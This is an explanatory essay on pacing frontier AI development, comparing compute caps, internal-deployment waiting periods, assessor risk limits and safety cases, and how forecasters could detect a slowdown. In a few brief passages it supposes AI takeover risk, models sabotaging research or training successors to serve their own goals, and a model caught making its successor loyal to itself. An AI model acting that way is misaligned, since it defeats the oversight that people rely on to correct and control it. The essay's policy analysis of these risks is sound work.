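Dean and Larsen worry most about research on compute that the company doesn't own, and about capabilities work that staff classify as something else. Both can happen without an outright lie, because a team under pressure to meet the cap will tend to decide doubtful cases in its own favour. They concede that their basic method would not be reliable under the pressure of a real slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%, and floors that leave only 5% for capabilities would be very hard to verify.

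Compute is also an imperfect measure of progress. Epoch AI notes that training for step-by-step reasoning often improves a model more per unit of compute than other methods applied after pretraining, and that the tools around a model affect what it can do. A company under a compute cap would move its remaining compute to whatever improves its models most. This is why the AI Futures Project also wants the government to test unreleased models and tighten the limits if capabilities rise too fast.

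How much a compute limit slows progress depends on whether researchers can make progress without compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. That would reduce the recent trend from three doublings a year to one and a half. But the model assumes that new algorithms come from experiments and that compute limits experiments, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone.

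*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining improvements used by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation greatly. However, the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive improvements had been doubling every year, so future improvements may need more than past ones did. Both papers describe research by people. When AI agents do the research, a cap limits the number of researchers as well as their experiments, because both run on the same chips.

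A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also allows more compute for that research as the company grows. The AI Futures model assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold, according to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*. At that rate, a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% would return to its original amount of research compute in about 14 months, and that amount would then keep growing at the same rate as before the cut. To slow progress for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or cap the absolute amount.

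### A waiting period for new models

In his November essay, Amodei proposes that companies at first wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for AI research, and that a government agency be able to lengthen the wait substantially. The AI Futures Project's much stricter version would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Neither version limits chips or human staff. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

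annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, explains how this could work in practice. During training, developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints. The developer would send an auditor a hash of a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint computed from the exact numbers that make up the model. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but any change to the model produces a different hash. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The fingerprint prevents a company from registering an early version and then putting a stronger one to work.

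A developer might also try to avoid the rule by upgrading its models in small steps, none of them "significant". annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps add up until they trigger the rule. A developer that understated a model's abilities would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model already causing damage.

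The company could meanwhile keep training the checkpoint. annawang considered forbidding this too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that algorithmic improvements would accumulate unused until training resumed. The auditor's hardest job is to tell what counts as AI research. An engineer who asks a new model to check a safety test may get advice that also improves the next model. The auditor therefore needs records of what each model did, much like those Larsen and Dean want for a compute cap.

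Some rules of this kind make only the developer's own staff wait, so the public can use a new model before the developer's researchers can. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because society sees new capabilities before they speed up the next round of research. However, a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for AI research at once. A rule that covered everyone's AI research would prevent this, but inspectors would then have to monitor customers too.

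### The AI Futures model and its estimates

The AI Futures model simulates a leading AI company. Its main inputs are the company's staff, its compute and how that compute is divided, and how quickly AI improves at coding and at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It then repeats a loop:

1. Training compute and the quality of the algorithms together set the capability of the best model.
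2. A more capable model takes over more of the coding and has better research taste.
3. Coding labour and compute limit how many experiments the company can run, and taste affects how much it learns from each.
4. The experiments produce better algorithms, which raise the capability of the next model.

In the model, compute follows a fixed forecast, so better AI doesn't bring its developer more chips. A cap reduces the compute available for training, experiments and AI researchers. With a waiting period, an older AI does the work in the second step.

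The model outputs the dates when AI reaches certain milestones. An Automated Coder automates software engineering so fully that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best people at AI research and can automate all of it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, so it could do nearly all white-collar work. According to ptd, the model places TED-AI at about 210 on the Epoch index. The time between these milestones is often called the takeoff, and a very fast takeoff is called an intelligence explosion.

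Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and measured the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best people at everything). The table shows their results alongside the AI Futures Project's.

| Rule | Modelled delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland |
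| 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | TED-AI | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | TED-AI | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | about a year | intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

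Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The cap would start in the same month. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, but the table shows the effect if a company kept to it throughout the takeoff.

A 60-day wait can delay AI development by more than 60 days, because each generation of models arrives a little later and so starts helping with the next one later. The delay is still modest, since researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind the newest one. They conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the "extra year or two" that he hoped for in September. That follows for a 60-day wait alone, but Amodei also wants agencies to be able to extend the wait and block dangerous models.

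These delays may look larger when compared with the time they would extend. ronbodkin gives July 2027 as the model's median date for TED-AI, about six months after the wait would begin. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lengthen those six months by more than half.

The figures are much less certain than they look. Lifland's numbers for the wait are medians, the middle results from many runs of the model with different plausible inputs, and those runs varied widely. In August, the AI Futures Project's own members gave median dates for the arrival of an Automated Coder that ranged from 2027 to 2030. Gould and Bostock's results roughly agree with Lifland's, but they come from the same model and would share any error in its design.

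ronbodkin shows how much the design matters. Some research judgement is easy to practise, such as guessing which small-scale result will still hold in a large training run, because the large run gives a clear answer. Judging whether a higher score makes a model more useful in the real world is harder to learn. The AI Futures model assumes that AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations (a measure of how widely human researchers differ) with each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin built a variant in which the harder kind of judgement improves by only half a standard deviation. TED-AI then arrived in February 2029 instead of June 2027. Changing this one assumption, which nobody has measured well, moved the date by 20 months, more than any rule in the table would. The estimates are therefore better for comparing rules with one another than for predicting dates.

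### Why compute limits act early and waiting periods act late

A fixed cut in research compute slows every stage of AI development by very roughly the same factor, so it adds the most months to the stages that would have taken longest. Suppose the next three stages would take 12, 6 and 3 months as research sped up. Halving the speed of research would add 12 months to the first stage but only 3 to the last. The AI Futures Project considers this a weakness of compute limits, because it expects the last stage to be the most dangerous and would rather have the extra time then.

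A waiting period, by contrast, slows development more when models are improving quickly, because two months can then separate a useful assistant from a far better researcher. When models improve slowly, a model from two months ago is nearly as good as today's, so using the older one makes little difference.

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let A be the research ability of a company's best model, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that A grows in proportion to the ability of the model in use. With no wait, A grows exponentially at some rate k. With a wait of length L, the research depends on the model from L months ago, and the growth rate g is the solution of

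g = k × e^(−gL)

A rule that imposes a two-month wait slows AI development more when progress is faster. If ability would have doubled every 12 months, it now doubles every 13.3 months, which reduces the speed by only about a tenth. A doubling time of three months becomes 4.2 months, and a doubling time of one month becomes two, halving the speed. The early effect is even smaller while people still do much of the research.

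For this reason, a waiting period may appeal to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast. As the AI Futures Project points out, if they are right, they give up almost nothing by accepting the rule. The rule also delays the use in research of models capable enough to sabotage that research or to train their successors to serve the models' own goals. But it is a poor choice for a government that wants a noticeable slowdown within the next few months.

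elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the wait for its longer-term effects. They also discuss a freeze, under which companies may never use models above a set level of capability for AI research. Under a freeze, AI's contribution to research stops growing at that level, whereas under a waiting period it keeps growing with a delay. They think the choice between a cap and a wait is close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is politically easier.

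### A risk limit judged by outside assessors

The rules so far restrict things that speed up AI progress, on the assumption that slower progress is safer, while a risk limit restricts the danger directly. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government appoint several independent assessors with the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's activities over a coming period lead to an irreversible catastrophe, such as AI systems taking control from people. The government would require the average estimate to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month. A company above the limit would have to add safeguards, withdraw a model or stop training until the average fell below it.

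The 1% monthly limit comes from an illustrative calculation by the AI Futures Project. The project supposes that a takeoff at full speed takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months and about 60% after 30, so a longer takeoff would need a lower monthly limit to keep the total the same. The project calls the 1% threshold enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

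An assessor has to look at almost everything, including how the models behave, how well the company monitors them, whether thieves could steal them, and what managers would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected. Even if the company has a written plan, the assessor must judge whether managers would follow it when doing so was expensive. A company could defeat a rule that depends on this judgment without hiding anything, by using its much greater money and expertise to persuade assessors that its models were safer than they were.

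### Compute caps against safety cases

The main dispute is whether to limit compute or to require safety cases. Under safety-case rules, a company must stop if outside auditors are not convinced that its model is safe. The risk limit is a numerical version of this rule. Lifland reports disagreeing with Amodei, seeing more promise in compute caps than in blocking models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities.

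The best argument for safety cases is that they respond to the specific safety problem. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. A safety-case rule makes the company withdraw the model until it has a solution, whereas a compute cap lets it keep using the model on fewer chips. The rule also rewards companies for choosing safer designs, such as models that reason only in steps people can read, even if they need ten times as much compute. A cap makes such designs less attractive because it makes compute scarce. Under a safety-case rule, a company with strong evidence of safety can also move ahead and then use its more capable models for safety research.

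Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, replies that nobody knows, even in theory, how to write a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them hard to approve. Development would probably continue as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Some dangers don't come from using a model. For example, thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if it never deployed anything dangerous.

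Caps are also harder to abuse. A limit on compute applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. A company might still bribe officials to ignore hidden research, but investigators can check where chips were running far more easily than they can prove that an assessor was biased.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests how hard the assessors' task would be. After eleven weeks there, METR still thought the company's speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The chance of a catastrophe next month is much harder to estimate than a speedup, and an assessor enforcing a 1% limit would have to tell 1% from 3%. At present, auditors could probably enforce a cap better than a risk limit, even with the errors that Dean and Larsen expect.

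The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. In August the AI Futures Project called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, provided that competent assessors existed, and Westover objects to relying on safety cases now. Both approaches also depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. A company that has agreed to withdraw a dangerous model could keep running it on chips that no auditor has counted.

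## Why would progress still look fast?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and 2025, so halving the current pace would roughly return the company to its pace in those years. Few people would call that pace slow. It was about 15 points a year on Anthropic's capability index. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, so if the two scales are similar, 15 points is nearly twice the gap between those models.

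Amodei is therefore probably right that progress "will still seem fast" under a slowdown of this size. The claim is less obvious for larger slowdowns. What the public sees of AI also depends on when companies release models, how much compute customers get and how many companies are near the frontier.

### Half speed on an exponential curve

Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon doubles every 105 days. It then doubles about 3.5 times a year, growing by a factor of 2^(365/105), or about 11. At half speed, each doubling takes 210 days, and the horizon still grows about 3.3-fold a year. In general, halving the rate of exponential growth reduces the yearly growth factor to its square root.

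The illustrative figure is close to the published ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, while METR's rounded doubling time of four months implies eightfold. The slowed rate in the example matches the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported as the long-run trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, both shorter than seven months.

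| Doubling time without pacing | Growth in a year | Growth in a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the long-run trend) | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 4 months (METR's published figure) | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 105 days (the example) | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 months (if the current speed doubled again) | 64-fold | 8-fold |

In the last row, a company at half speed matches the growth that METR reports for the frontier today. Cotra considers a faster case, in which the acceleration compounds and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Half of that speed would still be faster than anything people have seen. But a deep enough cut would be noticeable. At a quarter of full speed, the horizon in the 105-day example grows only 1.8-fold a year, and under a lasting pause it doesn't grow at all.

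Exponential growth also makes each year's gain look large compared with all earlier progress. At half speed, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 53 hours in a year. That 37-hour gain is more than twice the total gained in the history of AI up to that point. At full speed the horizon would reach 178 hours, but the public would never see that model and so could not compare it with the slower one.

Even the long-run trend would have brought a visible change in 2026. When the year began, the best model METR had measured could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. On the long-run trend, that task length would rise to just under 20 hours by December (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A programmer would notice being able to hand over two days' work instead of a morning's. Claude Opus 4.6 in fact reached about 12 hours within the first few months,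 although the estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal improvements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human completion time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anthropic's models crossed much of that easier range in 2024, which made their progress look more impressive than it was. A 3.3-fold gain takes more improvement today than it did then. The arithmetic of halving still works for current models, because their horizons are far beyond that range.

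Progress may look slower to people who judge AI by ordinary office work. Naam finds that the length of real tasks that agents could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If progress on such work is already modest, halving its pace could make AI seem to have stalled, even while benchmark scores kept rising quickly.

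### Models waiting for release

AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a company that slowed down would still have finished models to release. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton found from METR's graph of Anthropic's models that the best internal model was on average about 5 index points ahead of the best public one from late February to late September 2026.

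A stock of 5 points could hide a slowdown from customers for several months. If Anthropic halved its speed from 29 points a year to 14.5 but kept releasing improvements at the old rate, the stock would shrink by 14.5 points a year and last about four months.

Some of the stock is products rather than models. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September that early access to the Astra model had made staff so much more productive that they brought some plans forward by six months. Customers notice those products when they launch, which may be well after the model that sped up their development.

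The stock of unreleased models can make progress look fast only if companies release them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, describes employees who doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones. If the companies keep their models in-house, public progress could slow sharply while research continues at full speed.

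Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought this was already happening in August. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* (roughly, "the stronger the models, the less they dare release them"), reports his view that releases had clearly slowed. He said Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February and still hadn't formally released it. Meanwhile, the companies kept using their newest models to improve the next ones, and the gap between internal and public models widened.

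Some proposals would slow research while speeding up releases. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests that companies should not use a model to help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Either rule would give a company a strong reason to release its internal models quickly. If Anthropic released everything it had, the public would see a sudden gain of about 5 points, or two months' progress at the recent rate, just as research slowed.

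### More use of existing models

A company that does less research can sell the leftover compute to customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a compute cap, customers' share of compute more than doubles. Customers could run more agents, let them work longer and use them for tasks that are too expensive today. To someone who had never given an agent a long task, this would feel like a better model.

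Customers currently get far less out of these models than researchers do. Parekh estimates that a 36-hour research run in a laboratory uses 31 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In the same 36 hours, a customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million. These rough figures suggest that many customers could get noticeably better results from a model they already have by using more tokens. How many would do so depends on the price and on whether they have work that needs the extra tokens.

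Even if AI development stopped completely, people would keep finding new uses for existing models for some time. A model's abilities become visible only when someone tries it on a suitable problem, and businesses may take years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

In mathematics, wider use of AI models can look like improvement in the models. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems, one of many such results that year. Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the advances in mathematics impressive and unexpectedly fast "whether or not Astra is a lot more advanced than Sol" (both are OpenAI models). Better models clearly matter, because the models of a few years earlier failed at grade-school mathematics. But the number of solved problems also depends on how many problems people try and how much compute they use on each.

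Suppose a model can solve 50 of 1,000 open problems, and mathematicians give it problems chosen at random. If they try 100 problems in the first month and 400 new ones in the second, the model solves about 5 in the first month and about 20 in the second. Progress appears four times as fast, although the model hasn't changed. Once they have tried all 1,000 problems, there are no more new solutions.

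Repeated attempts can extend such a wave, but not indefinitely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the limit of its ability. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the last group.

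In mathematics, a researcher could separate the effect of wider use from that of better models by giving an older model the problems a newer one has solved, with the same compute and human help. Any problem the older model also solves is evidence of wider use, while any it fails to solve is evidence of improvement. Without that comparison, researchers can't use the number of problems solved to measure how fast models are improving.

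### Followers near the frontier

The public also sees models from companies behind the frontier. *The Release Clock* counted 12 model releases in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 29 days to 14 and then to 8, largely because more companies were releasing models. Each company also sped up, though none came close to one release every 8 days. Anthropic's average gap, for example, fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in early 2026. If every company took twice as long between releases but twice as many companies were releasing models, the public would see new models just as often.

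Release counts are also a poor basis for forecasts. *The Release Clock* extends its curve to one release a day by about 2029. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, fitted a line to the release dates of frontier models and got a daily release by January 2027. He questioned whether daily releases would make sense and suspected that by then companies would keep new models private by default.

Followers also continue to improve when the leader slows down. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. This implies the frontier has been advancing by about 24 points a year. If the leaders slowed to 12 points a year while open-weight developers kept going at 24, the followers would catch up in eight months. Until then, people who rely on open-weight models would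 see no slowdown.

Eight months is probably too short, because followers learn from the leaders. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. If the leader slowed down, followers would have less to copy, so they would probably slow down too as they caught up. The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, so followers in that field could keep improving for longer before they ran out of advances to copy.

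### Careful development and different expectations

Some supporters of pacing think it could make AI progress faster in the long run. Rao (2026) sums up this view in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan makes sense if haste causes delays later, for example when a company has to withdraw a model, investigate an accident or restrict a product so heavily that customers can't do much with it.

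Suppose a company trains a model in six months and then spends another six making it safe enough to release. If more careful training took nine months but left only one month of safety work, customers would get the model two months earlier. Dylan Patel reports that the release of Metis had been on hold for about six months, so delays of this size may be realistic. But nobody has shown that careful training would shorten them enough to make up for the extra training time. The argument also applies more to useful products than to raw capability, since a company can use an unsafe model for its own research before releasing it.

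Whether progress seems fast depends on what people expected. Mowshowitz observes that opponents of pacing say they want AI to go fast, but mean fast only by historical standards. Most signatories of the July statement want at least that much progress. They are trying to avoid something far faster, which many of their opponents don't believe will happen. Hammond, for instance, expects fully automated AI research to produce a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. Such leaps used to take three to six months. At half the speed Hammond expects, there would still be one every two days.

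High expectations can also make rapid progress disappointing. Greenblatt had seen fairly convincing reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. In August, Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, "but not much faster". Halving the pace of progress at Anthropic would return it to the pace of that period. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 might therefore find deliberately slowed AI progress disappointing, while most of the public found it bewilderingly fast.

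### What outsiders can infer from appearances

If progress would look fast with or without pacing, fast-looking progress is very weak evidence about whether a company has slowed down. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is pacing itself. The outsider also thinks the next six months have a 90% chance of looking fast if the company is pacing and a 98% chance if it isn't. If those months do look fast, the outsider should use Bayes' rule to lower the 30% estimate only to about 28%.

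Progress could also look slow either because a company has run into technical trouble or because it has decided to keep its best models for its own research. METR's public graph of time horizons doesn't show which, because METR publishes a model's horizon only after the model becomes public.

Amodei's prediction is therefore convenient for a company that promises to slow down but doesn't. If critics point to its rapid releases, the company can reply that Amodei predicted progress would still seem fast. To check that reply, critics would need to know how the company divides its compute and when its staff began using each new model.

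## How would a forecaster tell whether pacing had taken effect?

A forecaster would have to establish that a company changed how it develops AI, and that its models improved more slowly as a result. Company records can settle whether the company changed. The slowdown is harder to measure because it is the difference between actual progress and the progress that would have happened without pacing, which nobody can observe. Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate how a new minimum wage affected employment, and forecasters can borrow their methods.

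Some rules would slow progress too little for any of these methods to detect. In Lifland's modelling, a 14-day waiting period delays a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks. Anthropic's models have recently improved by 29 points a year on the company's own capability index, so two weeks of progress is about 1 point. The uncertainty in a single model's score is larger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on Epoch's index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A forecaster could confirm from company records that staff waited 14 days, but could not detect the delay in the scores.

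### Which indicators move first

| Indicator | When pacing would first affect it | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for capabilities research | within days | the company and its evaluators |
| Age of the models used for AI research | within days | the company and its evaluators |
| Pretraining loss | when the next base model is ready | the company, unless it publishes the figure |
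| Internal index scores | after the rest of that model's training | the company and its evaluators |
| Public releases and benchmarks | about two months later, or more | everyone |

Outsiders can't normally see the indicators that move first, but Anthropic has proposed that developers report some of them. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published five days after Amodei's essay, describes ways to measure how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, which the company expects to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. Anthropic plans to have several organisations' embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's) monitor these figures.

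Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). The company's accounts already give a rough baseline. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

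A forecaster could easily misread a change in that split. A move from capabilities research to safety research would not affect it, because both count as research. The customers' share would also rise if sales simply grew faster than research. And the accounts are in dollars, so they don't track the amount of compute when its price changes. Todd noted in the spring that chip rental prices had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. The forecaster therefore needs to know how much compute goes to capabilities research, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total.

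Even an accurate figure for the cut in research compute overstates the slowdown. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. On that assumption, halving the compute slows research by about 30%, and a company that wanted to halve its pace would have to give up three-quarters of its research compute.

Under a 60-day waiting period, the newest model that staff use for research would always be at least 60 days old, and an evaluator could check this against access logs from the first day. The share of research that AI performs would take longer to show an effect. Anthropic wants to know when AI goes from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for instance by choosing the direction of the research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly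 does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is a crude estimate of what would happen without a wait. If Claude reached those stages much later under a strict wait, that would be some evidence that the wait had worked.

Anthropic's measure of oversight does not track speed, but it still matters for pacing because Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe. By that definition, a company whose oversight kept getting worse while its models improved would not be pacing, however slowly it moved.

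Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, after its first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, expressed as perplexity, an equivalent measure. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

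A company can, however, improve its models greatly without lowering the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. According to a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. At Anthropic's recent speed, that difference is about half a year of progress. A company that held its loss steady and moved compute into reinforcement learning would appear to have slowed down when it had not. According to oaoage, Kaplan also worries that such a shift could make development more dangerous.

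A forecaster can compare only the rates at which different companies' losses fall, not the losses themselves. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split words into more fragments than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per fragment. Each company also tests its models on its own code.

Index scores for internal models reflect every stage of training, so they are the best single measure of how fast a company is improving its models. But they arrive months after the company has changed how it uses its chips, and one or two scores cannot show whether the pace has changed.

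### How long a break in the trend takes to find

The simplest test is to fit one line to a company's scores from before pacing and another to its later scores, then compare the slopes. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, and n models arrive at regular intervals of d years, the standard error of the slope is

standard error = (σ / d) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

For large n, n(n² − 1) is close to n³. Halving the observation window halves n, which makes the standard error about 2^1.5, or 2.8, times as large. A factor of about 1.4 comes from having half as many models, and the remaining factor of 2 comes from the shorter window, because the same error in a score tilts a short line more than a long one.

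Suppose Anthropic gives its staff a new model every month, each score has a standard error of 2 points (roughly in line with the interval for Gemini 3 Pro), and pacing cuts the slope from 29 points a year to 14.5.

| Models since pacing began | Standard error of the new slope | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.0 points a year | ±33 |
| 6 | 5.7 | ±11 |
| 12 | 2.0 | ±4 |
| 24 | 0.7 | ±1.4 |

After three models, the margin of error is larger than the entire old slope. After six, it is just small enough for a forecaster to tell half speed from full speed. If the company had only halved its research compute, the slope would fall by 8.5 points a year under Gan's square-root relationship, and detecting that would take eight models.

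These times are optimistic. They assume that the forecaster knows the old slope exactly and that pacing affects the very next model, but models already in training would keep arriving at the old rate for a while. They also assume that errors are independent, but models tested on the same benchmarks share some errors. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a new version of Epoch's index that should help, because it estimates uncertainty better and lets analysts compare two models directly.

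The recent acceleration at Anthropic took about a year to establish. METR dates it to October 2025 but published its estimate in November 2026, and that estimate still ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. Cotra reports that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a twofold acceleration.

Short windows can produce very different estimates. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic placed the break in its own trend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it placed the break at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor depends heavily on Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher. Todd warned at the time that a single model should hardly change anyone's best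 guess about the trend.

A forecaster who tries many possible dates for a change in trend and reports the most striking one will often find a change where there is only noise. This problem is easier to avoid with pacing than with most changes, because a rule has a starting date and the forecaster can fix the test date in advance, allowing for models already in training. Without such a date, different measures may point to different times. Epoch AI puts a 90% acceleration of its index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon in October 2024, although both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

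The forecaster should also choose the measure in advance, because someone who picks it afterwards could make a slowdown look large or small. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one break to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's factor for Anthropic's index is about 2. The two factors are for different companies, but they also rest on different units, and a given fall in loss need not correspond to a fixed number of index points.

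A straight line may also be the wrong curve to fit. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight curves. It fitted each one to the data up to a cut-off date, measured its error on models from the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. Several accelerating curves did well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. To test for pacing, a forecaster could fit the successful curves only to models from before the rule, then check whether later models fall below all of them.

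If later models stay on the straight line but fall below the accelerating curves, whether pacing took effect depends on which trend would have continued without it. This is a serious limitation, because many supporters of pacing mainly want to prevent further acceleration. If a company would have gone from 29 points a year to 58 but held itself to 29, there would be no break in the trend.

The speed of progress may also have changed even if no break is visible in the data. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows models five attempts and no outside tools. But it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to be confident of detecting a change.

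### Comparing paced and unpaced developers

A forecaster can estimate how fast a paced company would have moved without pacing by looking at similar developers that have not slowed down. Suppose the paced company's speed falls from 29 to 20 points a year, while the speed of similar unpaced companies rises from 24 to 30. The company's own record suggests that pacing slowed it by 9 points a year. But if it would otherwise have sped up by 6 points, as the others did, pacing slowed it by 15. Economists call this method difference in differences.

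The method assumes that the companies would have changed speed by the same amount without pacing, which is doubtful for AI developers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending has been growing only threefold a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A company whose compute grows faster than its rival's is likely to gain on it with or without pacing. A forecaster should at least check whether the companies' speeds changed by similar amounts before the rule began.

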